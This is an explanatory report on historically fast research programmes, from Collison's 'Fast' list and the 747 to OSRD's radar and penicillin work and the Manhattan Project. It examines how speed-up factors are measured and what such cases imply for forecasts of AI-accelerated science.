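# Fast research and development programmes in history, and what they imply for science done with AI

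## What counts as a fast research programme, and how is its speed measured?

A fast programme is an organised research or engineering effort that reaches a stated goal in much less calendar time than comparable efforts. The usual examples come from the Second World War (radar, mass-produced penicillin, the atomic bomb), the Cold War (the Polaris missile, the Apollo Moon landings) and 2020, when several firms developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year. People now cite these programmes in arguments about how much artificial intelligence could speed up science.

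The best-known collection of cases is "Fast", a web page by Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. It has 24 entries, most of them with a duration and a source. Nine are construction projects, such as the Empire State Building (410 days) and the Alaska Highway (234 days). Five are vehicles or computers, including the first nuclear submarine. Three are pieces of software, and three are commercial launches (a credit card, the iPod and Amazon Prime). The other four are the Apollo 8 flight, the Berlin Airlift, a year of population growth in Shenzhen, and the COVID-19 vaccines.

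Very little of the work on Collison's list is research. Several entries involved hard engineering, but only the vaccines depended on a scientific question that nobody could answer at the start, which was whether the candidate would protect people. Collison does not present the page as a dataset, and he asks readers for more entries, preferably with sources, and for pointers on the BioNTech vaccine, whose dates he had not established. He notes that the infrastructure projects fall disproportionately before 1970. Every entry is a success, so the list can show that a given speed was possible, but not how often people who aim for it achieve it.

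### Baseline and speed-up factor

A project is fast if it takes less time than comparable projects normally take. That normal time is the baseline, and the speed-up factor is the baseline divided by the time the project actually took. For example, a project that finishes in two years against a baseline of six has a speed-up factor of three.

Collison gives the numbers for one such comparison. France's first high-speed railway opened 1,975 days after the government approved the plan for it. California's is due to open its first phase in 2033, around 13,000 days after the state formed an authority to build it, which is 6.6 times as long. But the French count starts after a plan had been made, while the Californian count includes the time the new authority needed to make one. Start dates also differ between two other projects on the same page. San Francisco's Van Ness bus lane took about 7,600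 days from its proposal, while the Empire State Building took 410 days from the start of construction. The slow projects may well still be slow if measured from matching dates, but the factor would shrink by an unknown amount.

Companies that try to shorten product development have this problem too. The book section *Types of Time-To-Market* describes a firm that halved the time between approving a project and selling the product. But it had added work before approval, and when consultants counted that work, the gain disappeared. *Time-to-market in days for new product/service development projects*, a measure from the benchmarking organisation APQC, avoids this problem by fixing both dates. It runs from when a firm first assigns resources to when the product is ready for sale. Historical programmes have no such convention, so whoever quotes a duration has chosen the start and end dates, often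 without saying so.

### How the dates change the answer

Collison says the first prototype of JavaScript, the programming language that runs in web browsers, took ten days in May 1995 and that a beta version shipped in September. Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020), in *JavaScript*, agree on both points and give the later dates. Brendan Eich created the language, so this is partly a participant's account. No record of the exact ten days survives, though he believes they were 6 to 15 May.

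After ten days Eich had a minimal language, loosely attached to an unfinished browser, which was enough to show his colleagues at the browser company Netscape that the idea was feasible. He spent the summer connecting it to web pages and making the prototype ready to ship. Netscape froze the feature list in August 1995 and released version 1.0 in March 1996, with known bugs and without some planned features. Wirfs-Brock and Eich regard the initial definition and development as complete only with version 1.1, in August 1996. The project therefore took ten days, about ten months or about fifteen months, depending on whether it ended with the prototype, version 1.0 or version 1.1. The longest figure is at least 45 times the shortest.

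Eich also built on earlier work. He had written small special-purpose languages at two previous employers, and he borrowed most of JavaScript's syntax from C and part of its object model from a research language called Self. These are examples of groundwork, meaning the knowledge, tools and trained people that existed before the start of the period being timed.

Groundwork matters even more for BankAmericard, the credit card that later became Visa. Collison says Dee Hock had 90 days to launch it "from scratch" and signed up more than 100,000 customers. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007), a doctoral history of Visa that relies partly on Hock's autobiography, confirms the 90 days but describes a much smaller task. Bank of America had launched the card in Fresno, California, in September 1958 by posting 60,000 unsolicited cards to households. The programme was profitable by May 1961, and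 the bank later licensed it to banks in other states.

Hock worked for one of those licensees, a bank in Seattle. In 1966 he and his boss had 90 days to start its local programme. The $25,000 licence fee bought them a brand, accounting software and a training session with so little practical advice that they spent the following week touring other banks' card centres. They then issued 100,000 cards and recruited merchants to accept them. Ninety days is a fair measure of how fast a bank could open a franchise, and should be compared with the launch times of other licensees. It leaves out about eight years if it is used to measure how long it takes to create a new payment card.

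The start and end dates of the Boeing 747 programme are both open to question. Collison counts about 930 days from a decision in March 1966 to the completion of the first aircraft on 30 September 1968. *Bill Allen and Pan Am's Juan Trippe on Steps to 747*, a caption in Boeing's picture archive, dates the start of the programme to 13 April 1966, when the airline Pan American announced its order. The end date is more doubtful. Boeing showed the aircraft to the public on 30 September, but it was then only 78 per cent finished and not ready to fly, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *747 Production*.

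The Boeing 747 first flew on 9 February 1969. Ten months of testing followed, at the time an unmatched pace for a large passenger jet, and the regulator certified the aircraft on 31 December, according to the Pan Am Historical Foundation's *The 747 Testing Program*. It first carried paying passengers on 22 January 1970, according to DW's *5 decades of flying high*. The programme can also be counted from December 1965, when Boeing and Pan American signed a letter of intent, according to Rumerman's *The Boeing 747*.

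| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Production go-ahead, 12 January 1968 | Public roll-out, 30 September 1968 | 262 |
| Pan American's order, 13 April 1966 | Public roll-out, 30 September 1968 | 901 |
| Pan American's order, 13 April 1966 | First flight, 9 February 1969 | 1,033 |
| Pan American's order, 13 April 1966 | First airline service, 22 January 1970 | 1,380 |
| Letter of intent, December 1965 | First airline service, 22 January 1970 | about 1,500 |

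In its own product history Boeing adds yet another figure, "roughly 16 months" to build the aircraft, without saying which months.

Whether the 747 was fast depends on the baseline. HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State, calls the schedule very short by Boeing's standards, given that the design was incomplete and the factory did not exist when Pan American signed. But Boeing had rolled out the first of its smaller 727s 722 days after announcing the aircraft on 5 December 1960, while the 747 took 901 days to reach roll-out. Measured against the 727, the 747 was slower, with a speed-up factor of 722 ÷ 901, or 0.8. A fairer comparison would be another airliner of the same size that also needed a new factory, but in 1966 there was none. Much research is also the first of its kind and so has no clean baseline.

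### The critical path

Dates show how long a project took. Explaining why it took that long, or how a faster tool would have changed its duration, also requires knowing the order of the tasks. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible duration of the project.

Suppose a laboratory wants to put a new instrument into service. One team designs it (6 months), builds it (8 months) and then calibrates it (4 months). Meanwhile, a second team prepares the site (5 months) and then trains the operators there (7 months). The instrument can enter service when both teams have finished. The first team takes 6 + 8 + 4 = 18 months and the second takes 5 + 7 = 12, so the project takes 18 months, although the five tasks add up to 30.

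| Change | Instrument chain (months) | Site chain (months) | Whole project (months) | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Halve the training | 18 | 8.5 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Halve the building | 14 | 12 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Halve the design and the building | 11 | 12 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Design and build instantly | 4 | 12 | 12 | 1.5 |

Halving the training time removes three and a half months of work but doesn't bring the finish forward, because the operators would only wait longer for their instrument. Halving the building time brings the finish forward by four months. Halving the design time as well removes another three months of work but brings the finish forward by only two more, because the site chain is now the longer one. Speeding up design or building beyond that point would not shorten the project, which would take twelve months even if both were instant.

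The 747 ended up in this position. Its engines were underpowered because the aircraft had grown heavier during design, and Rumerman writes that at one point in early 1970 some 30 aircraft stood at the plant waiting for the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, to correct the fault. Assembling aircraft faster would only have added to the number waiting. The imbalance was different for Moderna's vaccine, which took 45 days to go from the published genome to the first shipped batch and then, by Collison's count, 266 days to go through trials and regulatory work.

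### Discovery, engineering and construction

Collison's list mixes kinds of work that have different limits on their speed. Building at scale means repeating steps that people already know how to do. Its speed depends on crews, materials, land and permits, and a sponsor can often speed it up by paying for more of them, since several crews can work on different stretches of a road at once.

Engineering a known principle is less predictable. Boeing knew that large jets could fly, and engine makers working on the C-5A military transport had already developed the type of engine Boeing needed. But nobody knew whether this particular combination would work, and finding out took tests and then repairs. According to Rumerman, the engine repairs alone took a year after the aircraft entered service.

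In discovery, people do not know whether an answer exists or which attempt will find it. More researchers help if they can try separate ideas at the same time, but help much less if each attempt depends on the result of the last. Nobody can reliably schedule discovery, and since each discovery happens only once, there are seldom enough comparable cases for a baseline.

Speed in one of these kinds of work is therefore weak evidence about speed in another. The US Army's 234-day push to build a road through to Alaska is some evidence of what labour and machinery can do when the method is settled, but almost none about whether twice as many chemists would find a drug in half the time. Large programmes also combine several kinds of work, so a single duration doesn't show which part was quick. To build the 747, Boeing also had to clear a wooded hillside, move more than four million cubic yards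 of earth and put up the largest building in the world by volume, and HistoryLink reports that construction barely kept up with the schedule.

### What the cases would have to show about AI

Forecasts about AI and science often give a speed-up factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that advanced AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological development in less than a decade, a speed-up of more than ten times relative to the pace of the last century. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on the narrower question of whether progress in AI itself could speed up threefold, fitting six years of progress into two. Forecasters put the chance at 18 per cent in scenarios where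 AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

Governments and researchers also invoke the historical programmes by name. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that set up a US programme of AI for science, calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the programme's scale to Apollo. The Department of Energy (2025) announced that the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Productivity is output per unit of input, so it can double without any single project finishing sooner.

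*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as small groups of thinkers directing a very large apparatus that carried out their ideas, and argues that AI mainly enlarges the apparatus. If 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and AI reduces the time for it to nearly nothing, the other 10 per cent still has to happen in sequence, so research can become at most ten times faster. The 90 per cent is an assumption, however, and the tenfold limit holds only if routine work takes up the same share of elapsed time as it does of labour.

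The old programmes can inform such forecasts only if four conditions hold. First, they must still look fast when measured between matching start and end dates and against a reasonable baseline. Second, the time they saved must have come from things AI can supply, such as more research labour or better decisions, and not mainly from groundwork, suspended rules or money for factories. Third, that labour must have shortened the critical path in the same kind of work that the forecast covers. Fourth, the features that people credit for the speed must be less common in programmes that tried to go fast and failed.

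## How did the United States develop radar and mass-produced penicillin within a few years of war?

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised much of the civilian research for the United States armed forces. It funded the laboratory that developed American microwave radar, helped bring penicillin into mass production, and ran the early research on the atomic bomb. Microwave radar and penicillin both began with British discoveries. American laboratories and firms brought each into widespread use about three years after the discovery reached the United States.

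### How OSRD bought research

In June 1940, while the United States was still at peace, Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of scientists to work on weapons. Bush was an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee that month, and a year later he placed it inside a larger agency run by Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). OSRD could fund development as well as research, and it had a second branch, the Committee on Medical Research.

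Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put OSRD's peak full-time paid staff at 850 and its total spending at over $536 million. It could stay small because it contracted out its research. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors. Before the war, the federal government had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture.

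Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own specialists, the armed services or an Allied government. The specialists turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, likely contractors, cost and duration. The committee, which included an Army and a Navy member, voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests on the spot. In medicine, laboratories proposed projects and panels of researchers graded them. Bush's first condition was that a project would help win the war, so OSRD mostly applied existing science.

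To find contractors, the committee surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 and listed their staff, facilities and current research. It preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people, buildings and instruments, and it cared more about speed and quality than about cost.

The contracts themselves were new. A government usually specifies what it wants to buy and invites bids. Bush explained in a letter after the war that this fails for research because neither side knows what the research will find or what it will cost (quoted in Larry Owens, 1994, *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*). An OSRD contractor therefore agreed only to study a stated problem and report by a given date, and OSRD paid whether or not the contractor solved it. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and OSRD extended them if the work was going well. OSRD could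 review a project within a week and then send a letter of intent, so that work began weeks or months before the two sides finished negotiating and signed the contract.

Contract negotiations with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) could be long, especially over patents. OSRD's first terms let the government decide who would own any invention. Several firms refused to sign because they would be lending their best people at cost and might lose the rights to work they had begun with their own money. OSRD then agreed to give contractors the first right to a patent, while the government received a free licence for military use. It kept the original terms for medicine and for large university laboratories that it had equipped.

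OSRD also paid overheads, the general running costs that a contractor cannot assign to one project. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that OSRD began with flat rates of 50 per cent of labour costs for universities and 100 per cent for firms. These were simple to apply but inaccurate. When OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that it had overpaid about half of them and underpaid a tenth.

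When nobody knew which solution to a problem would work, OSRD often funded several at once. In the search for malaria drugs, firms and universities tested more than 14,000 compounds. A central survey recorded the results so that laboratories did not repeat each other's work or leave gaps. Firms could submit compounds in confidence, though OSRD's leaders and the head of the malaria programme disagreed about how much firms should have to disclose.

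The last part of the system was the link to users. Army and Navy liaison officers followed individual projects and arranged field tests. Soldiers who tested new equipment without expert help often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists with it.

### Microwave radar

A radar set sends out radio waves and detects their echoes from distant objects. American forces already had working sets in 1940, but these used long wavelengths. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) gives 1.5 metres for a Navy set and 3 metres for an Army one. The width of a radar beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so at 10 centimetres an antenna one-fifteenth as wide as the Navy's would produce an equally narrow beam. This made it possible to build accurate sets small enough for aircraft.

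The obstacle to microwave radar was the lack of a strong enough source of microwaves. A committee under Alfred Loomis, a financier with a private laboratory, looked for one and found none, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the successor to the wartime radar laboratory. The British physicists Henry Boot and John Randall had just built one, the cavity magnetron. It was a new version of the magnetron, a type of vacuum tube that dated from 1916 and had shown little promise, according to *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (Brittain, 1985). A British mission under Henry Tizard brought a cavity magnetron to the United States in September 1940. The device was the size of a bar of soap, and in its first American test it produced more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.

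The groundwork therefore included the principle of radar, several years of experience with longer waves, and the one component that the Americans lacked. The new research began almost at once:

- **October 1940:** Loomis's committee chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as the site of a new laboratory. MIT had some microwave specialists and was close to the sea and an airport. The organisers recruited much of the core staff at a physics conference there that autumn.
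- **10 November 1940:** Work began at the Radiation Laboratory, whose name was meant to mislead outsiders, with about 20 scientists and no final contract.
- **December 1940:** The staff tested a primitive set on a roof at MIT.
- **January 1941:** They were using new sets to track aircraft around Boston.
- **February 1941:** The Army asked for experimental sets to put in its aircraft.

The first working set took weeks to build, but developing reliable sets suited to each use took years. The laboratory's first projects were a radar for night fighters, one for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. Gross and Sampat describe the work as sequential, with each version improving on the last. The parts of a radar set also depend on one another. When someone suggested that the laboratory had grown too large and should be divided among several universities, the committee refused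 because it thought a split would make the laboratory less efficient. The laboratory eventually employed about 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems.

By 1943 the core technology was well advanced and the laboratory's staff were turning to production. They had expected to hand laboratory models to manufacturers, but few firms had made anything similar, and those that had were busy with other war orders. So manufacturers sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device and draw up plans, and the partners built and tested prototypes before setting up production lines. In the last years of the war, manufacturers' engineers often worked on a project from start to finish, and the researchers followed it into the factory. The laboratory also made small batches itself when the armed services could not wait.

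Radar's effect at sea was visible about three years after the Tizard mission. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, U-boats sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943 combined. Aircraft with radar destroyed 25 U-boats in those two months. Radar doesn't explain the whole change, because the Allies had also gained more escorts, longer-range aircraft and better code-breaking. On land, a microwave set for aiming guns replaced an older one that the Germans had learned to jam. According to an account quoted by the American Physical Society, the new set caught them unprepared. By 1945 the US military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

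### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's group at Oxford began to purify the active substance, penicillin, in 1939, but they could not make enough for proper human trials, and British firms were too stretched by the war to help.

Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States in the summer of 1941. They got help from staff at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, who already knew how to grow moulds at high yield. They also met Alfred Richards, the chairman of OSRD's medical committee, who promised to help speed up production.

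Most of the new research was on how to grow more mould. At first it grew only on the surface of a liquid in flasks, so output depended on how many flasks people could fill and tend. The Peoria researchers fed it lactose and corn steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, and found higher-yielding strains. The best strain, found after a worldwide search, came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market, according to the USDA's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*. The researchers also learned to grow the mould submerged, throughout the liquid in a deep tank. According to Time's wartime report *Penicillin Production*, the tanks cut the growth cycle from six days to three and helped reduce the price by nearly 85 per cent. Adding staff would not have made the mould grow faster under the old method.

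At this stage, OSRD mainly helped by bringing the parties together. In October 1941 Bush met four drug firms, Merck, Pfizer, Lederle and Squibb. Three would not commit to sharing information, and Merck feared that sharing would break antitrust law. By December the firms had agreed to send periodic reports, which OSRD could circulate at its discretion. All four paid for their own research and worked without OSRD contracts. Sampat suggests that the patent terms or the prospect of government control may have put them off.

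Clinical testing ran alongside this work. While penicillin was scarce, the firms let OSRD's medical committee decide who received it. Hospitals got it free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. The results persuaded the military to adopt the drug widely.

Another agency, the War Production Board, was responsible for scaling up penicillin production. It contacted 175 possible producers, chose about 20, and helped them get equipment and materials. The new plants cost roughly $30 million, and private firms paid nearly three-quarters of that, with tax relief from the government. Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for large-scale submerged production on 1 March 1944, according to Sundin (2024), in *Today in World War II History*.

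One patient needed about a million units of penicillin, so the output figures convert easily into treatments:

| Date | US output per month (units) | Patients that could be treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| June 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

Monthly penicillin output rose about 276-fold from June 1943, when it was 425 million units, to June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings. Gross and Sampat took the monthly figures from OSRD's official history, but the 2020 version of their paper dates the 425 million units to June 1943 and the 2022 version to December. June is more plausible, because HistoryNet gives total output for 1943 as 21 billion units, and a year at 425 million a month would yield only about 5 billion.

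The same numbers cast doubt on both papers' claim that there was enough penicillin for Allied troops and civilians by 1943. The amount produced in all of 1943 would have treated about 21,000 people. The Army took 85 per cent of production in 1944, and ordinary pharmacies could sell the drug only from 15 March 1945, according to Bangladesh Post's *Penicillin WWII and commercial production*. Supplying the armed forces therefore took nearly three years from Florey's arrival, and supplying the public took most of another year.

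### The synthetic route and other disappointments

OSRD had expected to get penicillin by chemical synthesis, which Bush and Richards thought would be cheaper and more feasible than growing mould. The medical committee favoured synthesis and, Sampat writes, gave it more money. Nine firms, two universities and a government laboratory took part, and some scientists promised results within months. The programme did not succeed during the war, and OSRD closed it once natural penicillin was plentiful.

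Gross and Sampat report that historians have blamed the failure to synthesise penicillin on unexpectedly difficult chemistry, too little information sharing between British and American teams, and a shortage of penicillin for experiments. The synthesis programme may also have delayed the successful fermentation programme. Firms had to invest in fermentation plants before they knew whether cheaper synthetic penicillin would make the plants obsolete, and some accounts say that fear of this slowed them down. The synthesis research later contributed to the semi-synthetic penicillins of the 1950s.

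Sharing was also a problem in the natural penicillin programme. Bush complained that the firms had not shared their manufacturing methods widely, though he thought it unfair to demand this of companies that had paid for the work. Albert Elder, who coordinated the War Production Board's programme, later said that free exchange of information would have sped up progress.

The malaria programme took more than 20 per cent of the medical committee's budget, yet soldiers used atabrine, a drug sold in the United States since the early 1930s. Research solved the Army's problem by showing that atabrine was safer than doctors had feared and by establishing how much to give. The best new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war. One historian estimated that by 1942 malaria research was making more progress in a year than it had in the previous ten, but did not say how this was measured.

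The wartime programmes depended heavily on earlier research, as the work on vaccines shows. Before the war, researchers had isolated the influenza virus and established that a vaccine was feasible. Two years after OSRD's medical committee began work, the country could make 10 million doses for the Army. The effort to develop an anthrax vaccine fell short because there was too little earlier research to build on.

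### What the effort displaced

OSRD placed its money where it expected the quickest results, so most of it went to a few institutions and states. MIT received 23 per cent of all research spending and the California Institute of Technology 17 per cent. The ten largest university contractors together received over 60 per cent. Ten states received 94 per cent of the money for weapons research. OSRD's leaders chose to concentrate the money even though they expected criticism for it.

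OSRD also drew scientists away from other research. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, its research had already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) notes that the war interrupted research in other areas and lists the size of the damage as an open question. A full assessment of OSRD's speed would weigh it against what those scientists would otherwise have discovered, but nobody has a good estimate of that.

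Contracting with private organisations let Bush mobilise quickly. Owens argues that it also encouraged arrangements between government and contractors to multiply without control, which undermined the civilian oversight of research that Bush wanted after the war.

### Why crisis research needs different rules

Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) made the standard economic argument for public research funding. Private firms do too little research because its results are uncertain and the firms that pay for it cannot capture all the benefits. Governments can correct this by funding research, especially basic research. Gross and Sampat argue that this framework is incomplete for a crisis, when losses grow with every month of delay and spending too little does far more harm than spending too much.

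The value of funding parallel approaches depends on the cost of delay. Suppose two independent routes each have an even chance of solving a problem within a year. Funding both instead of one doubles the cost and raises the chance of a solution from 50 to 75 per cent. If another year without a solution would cost ten times as much as one route, the extra 25 percentage points are worth two and a half times the price of the second route. If the delay would cost only twice as much as one route, they are worth half that price. The same reasoning can justify building factories before anyone knows whether a product works.

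Gross and Sampat also argue that a crisis agency has to manage more than research. In ordinary times a funder can leave production and adoption to the market, but OSRD worked with users from the start, coordinated rival teams, and stayed involved through manufacturing and training. They suggest that the best structure depends on the problem. OSRD put interdependent work like radar in one place and spread divisible work like the search for malaria drugs over many laboratories. It funded parallel approaches where the science was uncertain and otherwise improved one design step by step.

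Gross and Sampat acknowledge that without a comparison case nobody can tell which of these features were essential, and that much of the evidence comes from participants with reputations and policies to defend. Penicillin weakens the case for the contracts, since the leading firms in the successful programme refused to sign them. The programme to make penicillin synthetically failed despite having the same urgency, the same leaders and several teams working at once.

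Gross and Sampat also warn that OSRD enjoyed conditions that other crises may lack. American industry was intact, and the country had a year and a half to prepare before it entered the war. The research community was small enough for Bush's circle to know most of the best people. OSRD's budget was effectively unlimited, and the military was its main customer and could order people to use the results. Some of the speed also came from an absence of rules. Researchers tested drugs on prisoners and on people in institutions, which would not be allowed today. Gross and Sampat think the model fits poorly where users are numerous and varied, as with technologies to limit climate change. In their 2021 paper, they leave for future research whether there are examples of failed crisis programmes and what those could teach.

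## How did the Manhattan Project produce a bomb in about three years?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development ran the early research. The Army set up its own organisation for the project in August 1942 and tested a bomb in New Mexico 35 months later. In August 1945 the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

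Counted from the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, the work took just over six and a half years. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the Department of Energy, gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| February 1940 | The US government first spends money on uranium research ($6,000) |
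| July 1941 | A British committee reports that a bomb is feasible in about two years |
| 13 August 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| February 1943 | Builders break ground for the first plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| 17 July 1944 | The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, gives up its first plutonium design |
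| 27 September 1944 | The first production reactor starts at Hanford, Washington |
| 2 February 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first Hanford plutonium |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test in New Mexico |

The project cost about $2.2 billion. In its most expensive year it took 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product and 1 per cent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The same share of the 2025 economy would be about $122 billion, as Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

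Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to the personnel records examined in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was high, with about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving each month, and Wellerstein estimates that half a million people worked on the project before the war ended. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand at most, and most of the others built or ran factories.

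### What physicists knew before 1942

By the end of 1941 physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which might split further atoms in a chain reaction. They also knew that uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that splits readily, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and that nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Glenn Seaborg, at Berkeley, had identified plutonium, a new element that a reactor could make from uranium-238. By May 1941 he had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely to split as uranium-235.

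Scientists still had to rely on calculations to judge whether any of this could produce an explosion. Nobody had achieved a chain reaction or confirmed that plutonium releases neutrons when it splits. In November 1941 American reviewers estimated that the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, was between 2 and 100 kilograms.

The estimates were little better a year later. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the engineer the Army had just put in charge, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. In his memoir, quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

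In 1941, officials' confidence in a bomb changed more than the physics did. Two American reviews that spring and summer gave Bush, the head of OSRD, no reason to expect a bomb in time for the war. The British report then described one that would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and be light enough for existing aircraft to carry. Bush took the findings to President Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt approved the effort in January 1942, three years after the discovery of fission.

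### Several routes to bomb material

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so chemists cannot separate them by ordinary reactions. Any method had to exploit the difference in the weight of their atoms, which is only three parts in 238. American researchers worked on four such methods, and on plutonium as an alternative:

- In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms bend more, so a separate collector can catch them. With the equipment of 1940, one instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram.
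- In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily, and many repetitions enrich the gas.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall.
- In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall and rises.
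- A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium. Since plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it, although the used fuel is dangerously radioactive.

James Conant, Bush's deputy, argued in spring 1942 against choosing among the methods early. They looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might make one of them six months or a year slower than another. Dropping any of them risked "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". In May the programme's leaders recommended pursuing plutonium and three of the uranium methods at once, leaving out thermal diffusion, which the Navy was studying separately.

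In November 1942 the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking its parts. They decided to build full-scale plants for electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and plutonium without building pilot plants first. On 1 December, a day before Fermi's team showed that a chain reaction worked, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plants for plutonium production.

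### The uranium plants at Oak Ridge

Concurrency means starting a later stage before an earlier one is finished. At the electromagnetic plant, code-named Y-12, for example, builders broke ground on 18 February 1943, but the engineers did not settle the design until 17 March. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets.

Y-12's equipment began to fail as soon as it started up in autumn 1943. Vacuum tanks leaked and shifted out of line, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. In December Groves shut down the first unit and sent its coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The second stage of the plant, which was meant to finish the enrichment, then needed a complete redesign. Gosling attributes the trouble to the lack of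 a pilot plant. A pilot plant might have exposed some of these faults earlier, but it would have taken time to build, and Gosling does not estimate whether skipping it saved time overall.

Gaseous diffusion was in a worse position. Work on its plant, K-25, began in 1943 before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier. That summer the project's leaders removed the most troublesome part of the design and decided that K-25 would only partly enrich uranium, leaving Y-12 to finish the enrichment. They still had no satisfactory barrier in early 1944.

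In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, suggested using thermal diffusion, a method Philip Abelson had been developing for the Navy, to partly enrich uranium before it went to the other plants. The method could not easily enrich uranium all the way to bomb grade. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, at Oak Ridge. It had 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant, and used steam from the power station already built for K-25.

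The three enrichment methods had begun as competitors, but none was producing enough alone. By spring 1945 uranium was passing through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. Each electromagnetic tank at Y-12 could process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in the feed roughly doubled the amount the tank collected. Lenfle points out that the plants could easily be connected without redesigning the whole system, because each took in uranium and gave out richer uranium.

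### Plutonium from Hanford

Designing the reactors took almost as much guesswork. Fermi's first reactor ran at half a watt and had no cooling system, while a production reactor would need elaborate cooling and shielding. In October 1942 Groves gave the Chicago scientists a week to agree on a design and told them a wrong decision was better than none. They chose helium cooling, but DuPont switched to water the following February, after new measurements showed that a water-cooled reactor would work.

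The chemical plant at Hanford had to scale up Seaborg's laboratory process by a factor of about a billion. While it prepared Hanford, DuPont built a small reactor and a pilot chemical plant for plutonium at Oak Ridge. The pilot plant showed that the chosen chemical was unsuitable for one of the later steps, so DuPont changed the Hanford plant.

The first Hanford reactor ran normally for about three hours in September 1944, then lost power until it stopped. The next day it restarted by itself and faded again. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. It built up while the reactor ran and decayed after it stopped. DuPont's engineers had given the reactor many more fuel tubes than the physicists thought necessary, and some scientists had complained of excessive caution. Filling the extra tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. The safety margin saved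 time because nobody had to rebuild the reactor.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos had planned to use a gun in both its uranium and plutonium bombs. The gun would fire one piece of material into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. If a stray neutron started the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met, the material would heat up and break apart with only a weak explosion, a failure called predetonation.

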